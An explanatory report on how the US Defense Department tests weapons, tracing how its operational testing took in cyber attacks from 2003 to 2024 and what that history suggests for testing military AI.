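# How US weapons testing took in cybersecurity, and what that teaches about testing military AI

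## How US weapons are tested before they are fielded

Weapons test and evaluation checks whether a weapon performs as its designers promised and whether troops can fight with it, before a military buys it in quantity. In the United States, the Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War, is responsible for this testing. Federal law sets the outline, an independent office in the Pentagon oversees the most important programs, and the military services run the tests. The system was developed to test aircraft, missiles, ships and vehicles. From 2014 the department made simulated cyber attacks a regular part of testing, and more recently it has begun to extend the system to weapons that contain artificial intelligence (AI).

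### Two kinds of test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, makes the usual distinction between developmental and operational testing in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Contractors and the government both carry out developmental testing, which gives feedback on a design before production or deployment begins. Only the government carries out operational testing, which comes later and examines whether the system works in realistic conditions. With a new radio, a developmental tester might measure in a chamber whether the set meets its specified power output, while an operational tester would give it to an infantry company for a week in the field and see whether orders got through.

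Section 139 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use in combat by "typical military users". For major programs, section 4171 does not count an assessment based only on computer modeling, simulation or program documents as the initial operational test. It also bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct the test, except in roles that the Secretary of Defense plans for them to fill when the system is used in war.

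In live-fire testing, a third type, testers attack a system in its combat configuration, or fire a munition at a realistic target, and record the damage.

In practice, developmental and operational testing overlap more than their definitions suggest. The current rules, in the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), encourage operational testers to use data from developmental tests, provided they have a formal process for deciding which data are good enough. The appeal is that faults found early are cheaper to fix.

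### Who runs the tests and who checks them

Until 1983, no independent official oversaw operational testing across the Department of Defense. In *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*, its testimony on the bill that proposed such a post, GAO was concerned that decision-makers were giving test results too little weight, and it blamed pressures such as a program's national priority, long lead times and special interest groups. The data sheets sent to Congress also left out test results, conclusions and known weaknesses. Congress created the post in 1983. *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire, Again*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group that defends the office, says the motive was to protect operational tests from the influence of the Pentagon's procurement bureaucracy.

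The operational test office is officially called the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. The President appoints the director, subject to Senate confirmation, and must give Congress the reasons for any removal. Under section 139, the director is independent of every official responsible for acquisition and may take views directly to the Secretary. The director may advise on developmental testing but may not be responsible for it, so the office never has to evaluate work it supervised.

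Its main powers apply at two points in a major program. Before an operational test can start, the director must approve the test plan in writing, including the funding. After the test, the director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The department may not make its final decision to go beyond low-rate initial production (the first small batches, which traditionally supply the units for the test) until the Secretary and the defense committees of Congress have that report. The committees must receive exactly the same text as the Secretary.

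These powers let the director stop an inadequate test, but not a weapon. The law requires a report before full production, but the report does not have to be favorable. The department may even send a system into operational use before the report exists, in which case the director must deliver it as soon as practicable. The office can therefore influence what happens to a weapon only through the information it provides, and the same will apply to whatever it finds out about cyber attack or AI.

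Congress amended the director's duties in December 2025. The first duty listed in section 139 is now to keep operational testing aligned with the objectives of the acquisition system, according to *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, PolicyRisk's online copy of the statute. This duty is a little at odds with the reasons for creating the office, although the statute still guarantees independence.

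The service test agencies, rather than the office, run the tests: the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force and the Air Force's operational test center. The 2024 rules define such an agency as an independent body that reports directly to the chief of its service, outside the chain that develops and buys the weapon. The agency plans the test, conducts it and writes its own evaluation. For a major weapon, staff of the operational test office then analyze the same data separately.

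Only some programs receive this second review. The operational test office's oversight list includes the major defense acquisition programs, as defined by law, and others that the director adds because of their cost, interest from Congress or the department, or their importance to a critical mission. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counts between 237 and 266 programs on the list from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then 173 in fiscal 2025, when the Secretary ordered deep staff cuts at the office. The cuts explain only part of the drop. GAO found that programs also left the list because testing had finished or because the department had canceled or merged them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The same article reports that, as of February 2026, the office oversaw just 15 of the roughly 110 programs on the middle tier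 of acquisition, a fast track for prototypes and quick fielding.

Outsiders can now see less of the results. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the office had removed all its public reports from its website. POGO has posted an archive of the annual reports and oversight lists.

### The master plan

The test and evaluation master plan ties a program's tests together. Work on it starts when the program starts. The program manager, who is responsible for the weapon's cost and schedule, charters a working group to write it. The group includes the service test agency, users, intelligence staff, developmental testers and specialists in fields such as statistics and cyber. For programs on the oversight list, it also includes the operational test office.

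The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) treats a program's test plan as an agreement between the program manager and the testers on how much testing is enough. The plan lists objectives, methods, responsible organizations, dates, costs, resources and known limitations. It also includes a table that matches each upcoming decision about the program with the measurements that should inform it. A working group revises the plan at each of those decisions and after any major change to the program.

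Each test event has a more detailed plan based on the master plan. For programs on the oversight list, the operational test office must approve both plans. Once testing starts, changes need the office's agreement. If the testers lose required data, the test is not complete unless the director waives the requirement. These rules help prevent a program from quietly dropping the hard trials, but they depend on people being able to write down in advance what they need to measure.

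Congress has begun to relax that assumption. Section 218 of a December 2025 law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, requires an alternative route for programs that the Secretary designates and for new programs "relating to software and covered hardware". These programs are exempt from the initial operational test, and they need no master plan if they have a unified test strategy and a data strategy. The director cannot require them to get approval before testing, but has unrestricted access to their raw test data and evaluates it continuously. Because cyber weaknesses and AI are both found in software, the traditional sequence of plan, test and report may apply least to the programs that raise the newest problems.

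### Three verdicts

Operational and live-fire tests end in judgments, and three of them matter most here. The definitions come from the 2024 rules.

A weapon is *effective* to the degree that a unit equipped with it can carry out its missions against opposition. Testers judge the whole unit, including its people, so a radar that meets every specification can still fail if its operators cannot understand the display.

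A weapon is *suitable* to the degree that troops can keep it in use in the field. Suitability depends on reliability, maintenance, training, safety, transport and spare parts. A missile that hits its targets but breaks down after a month in a ship's magazine would be effective but unsuitable.

A system is *survivable* to the degree that it and its users can withstand an attack and resume the mission. Testers divide survivability into the chance that an enemy engages the system, the harm a successful attack would do, and the time and effort needed to recover. The rules now include cyber attacks among the threats, along with missiles, jamming and chemical weapons. Testers also judge the lethality of weapons that attack targets.

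By law, the director's report on an operational test must address effectiveness and suitability. Survivability is covered by a separate section, 4172, which requires survivability testing of major systems before full-scale production. Section 4172 dates back to 1986 legislation, according to the operational test office. Congress required the director to monitor and review live-fire testing only in 1994, according to the amendment notes in PolicyRisk's copy of section 139.

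The final verdicts inform the decision on whether to start full-rate production or, for software, full deployment. Earlier in a program, testers give preliminary verdicts on a prototype or early version, which the program manager can use to fix faults before the next stage. According to the operational test office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office's work also informs design choices and the management of whole portfolios of weapons.

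### What a missile shot measures

This testing system works well for a weapon such as a new air-to-air missile. Testers take missiles from the production line and load them on a fighter flown by an ordinary squadron pilot. The pilot fires them at target drones that fly like the enemy aircraft the missile is meant to shoot down, and the testers record whether each shot hits.

Suppose 17 of 20 shots hit. The best estimate of the hit probability is 85 percent, with a standard 95 percent confidence interval of about 62 to 97 percent. If 68 of 80 shots hit, the estimate would still be 85 percent, but the interval would shrink to roughly 75 to 92 percent. A statistician can calculate before the test how much the interval will narrow with more shots. The planners can also spread the shots over different ranges, altitudes and decoys to learn under which conditions the missile does badly.

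Three features of missile testing make the calculation valid. First, the squadron will carry the same kind of missile that was tested, and programs must report major manufacturing changes that might affect performance. Second, testers know the threat well enough to build a drone that imitates it. Third, the outcomes can be counted, so two observers of the same shot will usually agree on the score.

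Real missile tests are more complicated. Enemy pilots learn to evade, and in electronic warfare each side has always adapted to the other. The estimate is also only as good as the intelligence on which the drone is based. But an enemy cannot redesign an airframe quickly, so a hit probability from this year's test will normally still be useful next year.

### Two properties without a single value

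An *adversary-dependent property* is one whose measured value depends on who attacks, how skillfully and for how long. One example is how well a ship's navigation network resists intruders. Two testers might spend a week on the network with publicly available tools and find no way in. Six specialists might then spend two months on it, with a copy of the software to practice on, and end up able to change the ship's position on the bridge display. The two teams would report opposite results, and both reports would be accurate, even though the network had not changed.

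With the missile, the testers were estimating one number for each set of conditions. Here the quantity of interest is a function,

P(break-in | attacker, skill, time),

and each test samples it at a single point. The function rises with skill and time, which makes the results lopsided. A successful attack proves that a way in exists. A failed attack shows only that this team did not find one in the time it had. Repetition does not help as it did with the missile, because the attempts are not independent draws: a team that has found a working method can often use it again and again, so 20 successes with one method carry little more information than the first. Nor can testers escape by reporting the worst case over all attackers, since the attackers who matter most are the ones they have never met.

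A *data-dependent property* is one whose value depends on the data that a system was trained on or meets in use. The plain example is the accuracy of a program that recognizes vehicles in aerial photographs, having learned from pictures taken mostly in deserts. Say it identifies 95 percent of vehicles correctly against sand and 60 percent against snow. On a test set with nine desert pictures for every snowy one, its accuracy is

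0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 percent.

Send it to a northern winter, where four pictures in five show snow, and the figure becomes

0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67 percent.

The program is the same and no enemy has touched it. Retraining on new pictures would change the 95 and the 60 as well.

A missile's hit rate also depends on the mix of shots, so the difference is partly one of degree. But engineers know from physics which conditions matter to a missile, and they can estimate performance between the points they tested. Nobody has a comparably short list of conditions for a program that learned from examples. Snow was easy to think of, but the condition that ruins performance may be a camera angle or a shade of paint that no one recorded. A single weakness can also involve both kinds of property, as when an enemy paints a pattern on a truck to fool the recognition program.

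So testers cannot measure either property from the system alone. They can measure it against a fixed reference, such as an attacker with stated skills and time, or a stated collection of data. The result then has a definite meaning relative to that reference, and its usefulness depends on how closely the reference resembles the real enemy or theater, and for how long. The 2024 rules partly account for this. They call for more frequent follow-on testing where software, AI or enemy methods change quickly, and they require program managers to set triggers for reevaluating a fielded system when its performance drifts.

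The Defense Department built its test system for other purposes and later added tests of resistance to cyber attack. It has more than a decade of experience with those tests but has only started on AI. Whether the cyber experience is a guide to testing AI depends on how the testers chose their reference attackers, what programs did with the findings, and whether a given AI weakness comes from an adversary or from the data.

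## Security checks on paper and attacks in exercises, 2003 to 2014

In the early 2000s the Defense Department already had a program, called information assurance, for protecting its computer systems. Dacey (2003), in *Information Security*, GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, noted that the department had described this program as aggressive. He thought the department still had work to do to meet the law's requirements.

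Over the next decade the department assessed its cyber defenses in two ways. Officials checked information systems against lists of required safeguards, and government hackers tried to break into military networks during large exercises. Scores on the checks rose, but the hackers kept getting in.

### Certification by list

To certify a system, a program's staff first assigned it one of three mission assurance categories, based on how much military operations depended on it, and a confidentiality level, based on how sensitive its information was. These labels determined which security controls the system needed. Controls are safeguards such as firewalls, backups and rules against default passwords. Assessors checked that the controls were in place, and an accrediting official then decided whether to accept the remaining risk and grant an authority to operate.

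Joining a network required a separate approval, called the authority to connect. Christensen, May and colleagues (2010) reviewed the rules in *Information Assurance Policy Cross Walk Out Brief*, with guidance from the Pentagon's test offices. They found that the services handled this approval differently, and that the policies as a whole were voluminous and hard to carry out.

Officials had understandable reasons to take a certificate as evidence of security. Certification applied one standard across the department, and an inspector could finish the work without finding a skilled attacker. Compliance was sometimes the stated goal. According to the Department of the Navy Chief Information Officer's *Acquisition Information Assurance Strategy Guidance* (2013), the primary purpose of a program's security strategy was to ensure compliance with a law on information technology.

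The writers of requirements for new systems had a similar habit. In an Army briefing, *Implementation of Defense Test & Evaluation in a Net-Centric World*, Nadeau (2010) complained that they asked for a "net-ready" performance measure instead of the ability to fight through a network attack. These measures were also checklists, and were open to individual interpretation. A program could therefore meet its requirements without anyone asking whether its system would hold up under attack.

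A list of controls cannot show that an attack will fail, because a control covers only the cases its designers foresaw. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) gives the example of a firewall that blocks traffic from a particular country. An attacker can appear to be in a different country, or can email malicious software for a user to open. In both cases an inspector would correctly record that the firewall was present, but whether the system resists an attack also depends on what the attacker does.

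In the engineers' terms that Christensen and colleagues used, certification *verified* that the controls were in place, while operational testing *validated* that they helped a unit carry out its mission.

### Attacks during exercises

In its appropriations bill for fiscal 2003, Congress directed the services and the combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, to evaluate cyber defense realistically during major exercises. They were also to evaluate interoperability, meaning how well systems exchange information. The service test agencies, the services' information warfare centers and the National Security Agency were to help. The operational test office oversaw the work and reported on it each year. *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability Evaluations During Combatant Command and Service Exercises*, the office's account of fiscal 2004, describes these arrangements.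 The Defense Department planned to spend $156 million on the effort through fiscal 2009. The effort later became the Cyber Assessment Program.

The program was meant to find and fix problems that could stop troops from doing their missions. Unlike weapons testing, it dealt mainly with networks already in use and the people who ran them.

A full assessment took most of a year. About nine months before an exercise, the test agency activated a red team to prepare the attack. Three months later, a blue team scanned the command's networks and reviewed its practices, with the command's cooperation. A green team then helped the command understand and fix the weaknesses. During the exercise, the red team attacked according to a scenario that fit the exercise's plot. Testers rated the defenders by the most capable attackers they could keep out, in three tiers: amateurs, skilled hackers with some resources,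 and state-backed experts.

In the first year, every blue team and every red team found vulnerabilities. Most were basic, such as open ports and intrusion detectors that nobody had installed or configured properly. Some old faults came back when staff loaded backup disks. The office also noticed an "unfounded trust" that certain networks were inherently secure, which made local operators less watchful. The office's *Information Assurance* chapter for fiscal 2005 repeated most of these findings and added that mock intruders routinely got past badge checks and locked doors, and often found useful information in unguarded trash.

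Commands that accepted all three teams seemed to defend themselves better than those that took only the blue and green teams. The assessments themselves may not explain the difference, because commands could choose whether to face a red team. The office attributed some of the improvement to the attention commanders gave to security when they agreed to a full assessment. It extrapolated its estimate for commands that took no part.

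The program grew from 18 assessments in fiscal 2004, six of them with all three teams, to 25 in fiscal 2009. But commanders had other training to complete during the exercises, and an attack that shut down the network could spoil it. The office's *Information Assurance* chapter for fiscal 2006 describes ground rules that usually kept red teams from harming the network or disrupting training. Many attacks were still simulated or confined to tabletop discussions in fiscal 2009, according to that year's chapter. The office warned that the results might give "a more optimistic portrait" of the networks' readiness than the facts justified.

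In fiscal 2012 the program completed 20 assessments, which the office summarized in *Information Assurance and Interoperability*. With few exceptions, red teams got in when given enough time. Most of the teams played low- or mid-level attackers. When they played more advanced attackers, the defenders often mistook the attack for a maintenance problem or a quirk of the exercise and did not report it.

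Commanders seldom let a cyberattack run its course. When they did, the opposing force sometimes learned where friendly forces were and suffered fewer losses as a result. Operational testers want findings like this because they connect a break-in to what happened in the battle.

*Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability (IOP)*, the office's account of fiscal 2013, gives the clearest comparison between the paper checks and the attacks. The office had planned 16 assessments but completed 12, after budget cuts canceled or shrank many exercises. Compliance with network standards had improved in almost every key area, but red teams still got in consistently, often with stolen or default passwords. A single password could be enough to open up a network. The office concluded that compliance was "necessary but not sufficient" and that missions were "at moderate to high risk" until commands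 could show otherwise.

In at least one assessment in fiscal 2012, strict enforcement of basic security requirements measurably reduced the red team's success. But installing a control did not guarantee that it worked well. The department was installing a standard package of security software on its computers, and in that year's assessments, most of the copies that the office examined had the wrong settings or worked poorly.

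It is hard to estimate the level of risk from these results because the exercises were unrealistic. Commanders held back the attackers, which made the defenses look better than they were. But most of the fiscal 2013 assessments tested only local defenders. The higher-level organizations that did much of the detection and response were usually absent, which may have made the defenses look worse.

The next year's results suggest that this absence was not the main problem. The higher-level defenders took part more often in fiscal 2014, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. But the office still rated at least one mission in each of 16 exercises at high risk from even the least experienced attackers.

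### The memos of 2009, 2010 and 2013

For new systems, the operational test office had separate guidance. Its 1999 policy was still in force in fiscal 2006, although the office had described an update as nearly finished in each annual report since fiscal 2004. Nadeau's briefing mentions a policy of November 2006, which the office replaced on January 21, 2009 with *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Information Assurance in Acquisition Programs*. This memo set out what became known as the six-step process:

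1. Decide whether the procedures apply to the program.
2. Review the system's category, confidentiality level and controls.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Look for vulnerabilities in operational conditions.
5. Evaluate how well the system and its defenders protect against an attack, detect it, react to it and restore service.
6. Evaluate whether operations can continue if the system goes down.

Only the last three steps involved operational testing. The system's category and confidentiality level determined how many steps a program had to complete, so a program for a less critical system with public information could stop early.

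The fifth step was the main departure from certification. The office's *Information Assurance* chapter for fiscal 2008 said that certification tended to concentrate on protection, meaning design and preparation. Testers used the six steps on 10 systems that year, including GPS and an amphibious assault ship, and paid extra attention to detection, reaction and recovery. By the end of fiscal 2009, at least 15 programs, including the F-15E fighter, the Patriot missile and a new aircraft carrier, had begun to build the new procedures into their test plans. Nadeau still saw a need for a common understanding of the six steps across the services and within the operational test office.

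Some programs thought that the cyber tests had to take place during the initial operational test. J. Michael Gilmore, then the director, corrected them in November 2010 in *Clarification of Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Information Assurance*. He wanted the tests done as early as possible once a system was running on its operational network.

Gilmore also required the test and evaluation master plan to identify the events that would supply evidence on cyber defense, the red team needed for the penetration test (an authorized attempt to break in) and the threat that the team would imitate. If the system shared a network with more critical or sensitive systems, he expected the team to imitate an attacker who would target those systems. A program that could not run such an attack on the live network had to name a closed test network and show that it was realistic.

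Gilmore expected programs to follow the 2009 memo if they exchanged information and were under his office's oversight, but he described its contents as guidelines and said he would consider exceptions case by case. He only suggested that the service test agencies consider the same approach for similar programs outside his oversight.

He also let programs reuse a penetration test from the past year, even if another organization had run it, provided there was enough information to judge the threat and the quality of the test. This avoided duplicate work, and the condition was sensible, but both the software and attackers' methods can change a good deal in a year.

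The third memo, *Test and Evaluation of Information Assurance in Acquisition Programs*, followed on February 1, 2013. It seems to have adjusted the six-step process rather than replaced it, since the office's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014) lists it with the 2009 and 2010 memos as part of the six-step guidance. The office also used standard templates to check how master plans dealt with cyber testing, reviewing plans for 34 systems in fiscal 2012 and 67 in fiscal 2013.

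### What the office thought was missing

In fiscal 2008 the operational test office complained that operational tests often produced "very limited data" on how cyber defenses worked in use. Many tests lacked the firewalls and intrusion detectors that would surround the system in the field. The attackers in exercises were also too weak, and the office acknowledged in fiscal 2009 that none of the improved defenses had faced an attack at the level it expected from a real adversary.

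The effect of attacks on missions was the hardest thing to measure. Commanders mostly forbade red teams from disrupting real networks, so testers had to infer what an attack would do to an operation from the vulnerabilities and intrusions they had seen. By fiscal 2013 the office was helping to build simulated networks where red teams could cause that disruption.

The tests also came too late. The office's fiscal 2013 report identified about 400 vulnerabilities across 33 systems, and developmental testers could have found roughly 90 percent of them, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Finds More Than 400 Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*. But Defense Daily's *DoD, GSA Issue Recommendations for Cyber Security in Acquisition Process* notes that the office did not establish whether they had. Better testing was the remedy if the testers had missed the faults, but it would not have helped much if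 they had found them and program managers had ignored them.

Weapons were largely outside the department's cyber policy throughout this period. The department had a separate label, "platform information technology", for computers built into special-purpose systems such as aircraft and missiles. Christensen and colleagues found that the department's policies for these computers were unclear. Those with no outside connection were exempt from the usual certification process, but they still had to be protected. The six-step process applied to some weapons, but only through the operational test office's own guidance.

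According to GAO, the Department of Defense began concerted work on weapon cybersecurity in 2014, after decades of warnings. That March, a new instruction replaced the old certification process with one based on risk, according to a department guidebook. In August, the operational test office replaced the six-step procedure with a two-phase test for every system under its oversight that could send or receive digital information.

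## The two-phase cyber test introduced in 2014

J. Michael Gilmore, still the director of the operational test office, signed the new procedure on August 1, 2014. He reasoned that cyber attack had become as real a danger to US forces as the missiles, artillery, aircraft and jamming that testers had represented in trials for decades. His memo ordered the service test agencies to include cyber threats "with the same rigor as other threats". By that logic, a trial of a networked air defense radar needed someone trying to break into the network as well as aircraft trying to get past the radar.

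Gilmore defined the system under test to include the operators and maintainers, their training and their procedures, as well as the hardware and software. The system's environment included the systems that exchanged data with it, the network administrators, the cyber defenders and the attackers. The test results would count toward the verdicts on effectiveness, suitability and survivability.

Gilmore defined an adequate test as one that gathered enough data to identify "all significant vulnerabilities" in operational conditions and their effect on the mission. No tester can be sure of having found them all. Gilmore also gave a more practical standard, which was that his office would judge a test's adequacy by whether the agency had followed the memo's procedures. He set no pass mark, such as a minimum time that a system had to withstand an attack.

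### Which systems had to take the test

A system under the office's oversight needed cyber testing even if data could move in or out only by USB stick. A system with a two-way data connection to an outside network, direct or indirect, had to go through two phases of testing. In the cooperative assessment, testers searched openly for vulnerabilities with the program's help. In the adversarial assessment, a red team attacked while a unit carried out its mission. For a system without such a connection, the service test agency studied the architecture and network protocols and proposed how much testing to do, which the office approved case by case.

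The word "indirect" brought in many weapons, because even a fighter that never connects to a network may depend on a maintenance laptop and on devices that transfer data from a mission planning system. The operational test office's later guidance, *Cybersecurity OT&E*, gives both as examples of indirect connections.

Programs that delivered software in many small releases did not have to repeat the full test for each one. The agency used earlier results and known vulnerabilities to assess the risk of each release, and proposed a suitable test.

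The department had just rebuilt its certification process around risk, but a program whose system had its authority to operate still had to go through both phases. Its master plan had to state whether the system would have that authority before the operational test and, if not, explain why. If a test uncovered serious problems that might require changes or a retest, the agency was to send the results to the accrediting officials.

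### The cooperative assessment

This phase's full name is the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment. A specialist team examines the system openly, preferably where troops will use it and with typical operators and administrators present. The testers read documents, inspect equipment, interview staff, run automated scanners and try to crack passwords. They also use exploitation tools, programs that take advantage of a vulnerability, to find out whether an attacker could use the weaknesses they found.

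Compliance checking remained as the first part of a larger test, and the minimum data begin with it. Gilmore listed 16 kinds of security control, all from a catalog by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. Testers verify, for example, that staff have changed the default passwords, that intruders cannot physically reach the data ports, and that backups and a recovery plan exist. Some controls involve people's habits, such as reviewing the audit logs promptly and telling the defenders about anything suspicious.

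The testers describe each vulnerability and the subsystem it affects, and give it a standard severity code. They explain what it means for the system's ability to keep attackers out, detect them, respond and recover. For every technique they try, successful or not, they record the starting point, the tools, the time it took and one of three grades of difficulty.

A *low* technique needs no formal training or material support. The memo's example of a user is a "script kiddie", an amateur who runs other people's tools. A *medium* technique needs some training and some support. Only an attacker with state-of-the-art training and ample support, such as a nation state, can carry out a *high* technique.

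Unlike the control checks, the grades indicate how skilled an attacker must be to get in. If every known way into a system requires a high level of skill, amateurs will probably fail to get in, but a foreign intelligence service may not. The grades are still the team's judgment, and they can go out of date as soon as someone publishes a tool that automates an expert's method.

Testers use a separate measure for passwords, counting how many they tried to crack and how many they cracked. For each cracked password, they note the privileges it gave, how hard it was to crack, and the reason it was weak, such as a default setting or low complexity.

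Gilmore let programs combine this phase with developmental tests if the setting was realistic and his office had agreed in advance. He wanted the agencies to share the findings so that the program could correct its faults. The red team could also use the findings in the adversarial assessment if it had too little time for its own reconnaissance. This makes the red team better informed than a real attacker who starts from nothing, but a real attacker may have years for reconnaissance, while the red team has only the time in the test schedule.

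### The adversarial assessment

In this phase, the service test agency brings in a red team certified by the National Security Agency. Ordinary users carry out a representative mission on a network configured as it would be in operation, with the traffic they would expect in the field. Local cyber defenders also take part, as do the higher-level organizations elsewhere that were usually absent from the fiscal 2013 exercises.

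The red team tries several routes into the system, all consistent with a *validated threat*, a description of an adversary's abilities that the intelligence community has approved for use in a test. The test plan has to identify the threat and specify whether the team will portray it. Without this rule, the simulated attacker's abilities would depend on which red team was available. Because the threat description is based on what intelligence analysts already know, it will probably omit methods they have never seen.

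Gilmore wanted the test to describe vulnerability "as a function of an adversary's cyber experience level", the route of attack and other relevant factors. A single attack by one team can test only a small share of the combinations of these factors.

The team was also expected to go beyond getting in. In most of the earlier exercises, commanders had stopped attacks before they did any harm. Gilmore wanted the team to exploit vulnerabilities fully and try to cause a *mission effect*, a measured loss of mission performance. The minimum data cover each stage of the contest between the attackers and the defenders:

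| Function | What testers record |
|---|---|
| Protect | For each attack step: starting position, technique, target, difficulty, time taken, success or failure |
| Detect | Time until defenders notice each intrusion, gain in privileges or exploitation, and how they noticed it |
| React | What the defenders did, who responded, whether it worked, and the time to mitigate each detected step |
| Restore | Time to restore the mission capability after each loss, and whether typical users can carry out the procedures |
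| Mission effect | Reduction in the measures of performance that testers already use for the system |

The last row keeps the cyber results comparable with the rest of the operational test. If testers already judge a radar by how many aircraft it tracks, they should report how many fewer it tracks under cyber attack. For department-wide business systems, they must also consider whether operations can continue, and for financial systems, look for opportunities for fraud.

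### When testers cannot attack for real

A red team cannot always carry out its most damaging attacks, because shutting down a ship's engines at sea could endanger the crew, and some networks support real operations during the test. Gilmore therefore allowed simulations, closed networks and cyber ranges (isolated copies of networks that testers can attack) if they were realistic and his office approved them.

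The Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR) is wary of such substitutes. Its *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2022) warns that testers may find vulnerabilities that exist only in the laboratory, or miss ones that exist only on the real ship. It is also hard to get authentic reactions from operators who know they are in a laboratory. OPTEVFOR therefore requires the test plan to record any use of a substitute as a limitation. The limitation's severity depends on how far the substitute differs from the real system and whether a test on the real system will follow.

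If testers cannot measure a mission effect in either setting, independent experts may estimate it as minor, major or severe. This is better than having no estimate, since a list of software flaws means little to a commander. But two panels could reasonably disagree about where "major" begins, and no one can calculate a confidence interval for the estimate.

Testers can also use a *white card*, a simulated event that they hand to participants in place of a real attack step. For example, they might use a card to tell an operator that the navigation display has gone blank. Gilmore allowed white cards in two situations: when the system was too fragile or too important to operations for a real attack step, and when the red team could not get in but the testers still wanted to see how people would react to an intrusion. He wanted them used only "when necessary", and testers had to record what was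 on each card and when they issued it.

A white card can provide good evidence about how a crew reacts and recovers, but not about whether an attacker could have caused the event. Testers who report that "the crew restored navigation in 40 minutes" therefore need to state whether a hacker disabled it or the loss was simulated with a white card.

### An invented example

Imagine a network that passes fire orders to artillery batteries. All the figures in this example are invented.

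If testers in the cooperative assessment try to crack 200 passwords and succeed with 30, they have shown that at least 30 are weak against the tools and time they used. The other 170 might still be cracked with different tools or more time. The 15 percent success rate doesn't measure how safe the network is. The privileges attached to each password matter more, because an intruder with an administrator's password may not need any others.

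In the adversarial assessment, the red team attempts 10 attack steps and succeeds with 7. Calculating a success rate of 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 35 to 93 percent, means little here, though it would be reasonable for missile shots, because the team chose the steps and the later ones depended on the earlier ones. The seven successes do prove that an attacker with this team's skills can get that far. A reader needs the difficulty grades to learn who else could. An amateur might manage the same if all seven steps were graded low, but most amateurs could not follow a route that depended on even one step graded high.

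The defenders detect 2 of the 10 steps. This count does not show whether those two steps succeeded. If both failed, the defenders missed every successful step. The count also does not show why the defenders missed the other eight. A sensor may have been absent or badly configured, or an operator may have seen the warning and been too busy to report it.

The median detection time of six hours is less reliable than it sounds because it is based on only two values, which might be five and seven hours or one and eleven. It also leaves out the eight steps that nobody detected. If testers included those, more than half of the steps would have no detection time, and the median would fall somewhere after the end of the test. Testers also need to compare the six hours with the attackers' pace. If the attackers needed two hours to reach the computer that sends the fire orders, an alarm after six hours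 came four hours too late.

Finally, the share of fire missions completed on time falls from 90 percent to 60 percent. A commander can use this number most directly because it shows how many more missions would be late. It does not show what a different attacker would achieve, and the commander also needs the restoration time to know how long the disruption would last.

The number of fire missions matters too. With 20 in each condition, the on-time count falls from 18 to 12, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one comparison in 15. Running more missions would reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but the result would still apply only to one attack by one team. If the testers had relied on expert judgment, they would have only a rating such as "major" instead of percentages.

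### What changed in 2018

The operational test office replaced Gilmore's memo on April 3, 2018, but kept the two phases. The 2018 memo added material from several other documents, including the military's rules for certifying red teams and a 2015 policy on financial systems. Under that policy, systems that manage money also need a cyber economic vulnerability assessment. The office's guidance recommends using an accounting firm alongside the cyber team.

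The memo also began grouping results under prevent, mitigate and recover. The department had recently changed its requirements process to count cyber attack as a threat to survivability, and the guide to those requirements grouped a system's defenses this way. The old measures fit the new groups fairly easily, with protection becoming prevention, detection and reaction becoming mitigation, and restoration becoming recovery. OPTEVFOR read the memo as requiring recovery within a "tactically relevant timeframe", so restoring a network the day after a battle would be too late.

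The office's guidance made three changes or clarifications. Where possible, testers should leave enough time between the phases for the program to fix what the cooperative assessment found, but not so much that the findings are out of date when the red team arrives. Each assessment can draw on several events instead of one. The test plan should describe an advanced cyber threat for every system, even a simple one.

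Testing against the advanced threat makes it harder for a program to look good by choosing a weak opponent. But when an expert team's attack succeeds, testers still need the difficulty grades to tell whether a less capable team would also have succeeded.

Under the guidance, planners should also list any abilities their cyber teams still have to develop. For example, a team may need tools for attacking data buses, the internal wiring over which an aircraft's computers exchange messages. Ordinary network hacking tools are of little use there because data buses do not use internet protocols.

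The scope of the 2018 memo was not entirely clear. It described its procedures as part of all operational testing in the department, but OPTEVFOR's 2022 handbook described the memo as applying to programs under the office's oversight. Some programs took advantage of the narrower reading. In a briefing, Standard (2021), a Defense Department official, listed excuses that the service test agencies had heard. One was that the memo was only a recommendation for programs under oversight, so everyone else could ignore it. Another was that a program had inherited its cybersecurity. A third was that a program already had an authority to operate and had done enough testing to get it. Some program staff were thus still treating certification as a substitute for the test seven years after Gilmore had separated the two.

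### The 2024 manual and the 2025 guidebook

In December 2024 the Defense Department canceled the 2018 memo and moved its contents into a broader manual, *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024). The manual covers physical weapons, cyber attack, electronic warfare, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and it applies to systems on every acquisition pathway. Gilmore had brought the rigor of conventional testing to cyber, and the department now extended the cyber test's division into cooperative and adversarial phases to other threats. Under the manual's definitions, a controlled explosion that damages part of a ship is a cooperative test, as is a penetration test of the ship's network.

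The manual is more specific than the 2014 memo about what access an attacker starts with. Testers must try each of the following that applies to the system: no physical or virtual access, virtual access alone, and both physical and virtual access. These correspond roughly to a stranger, a remote user and someone on the ship. Testers should include both the most likely and the most dangerous adversary actions that intelligence has validated.

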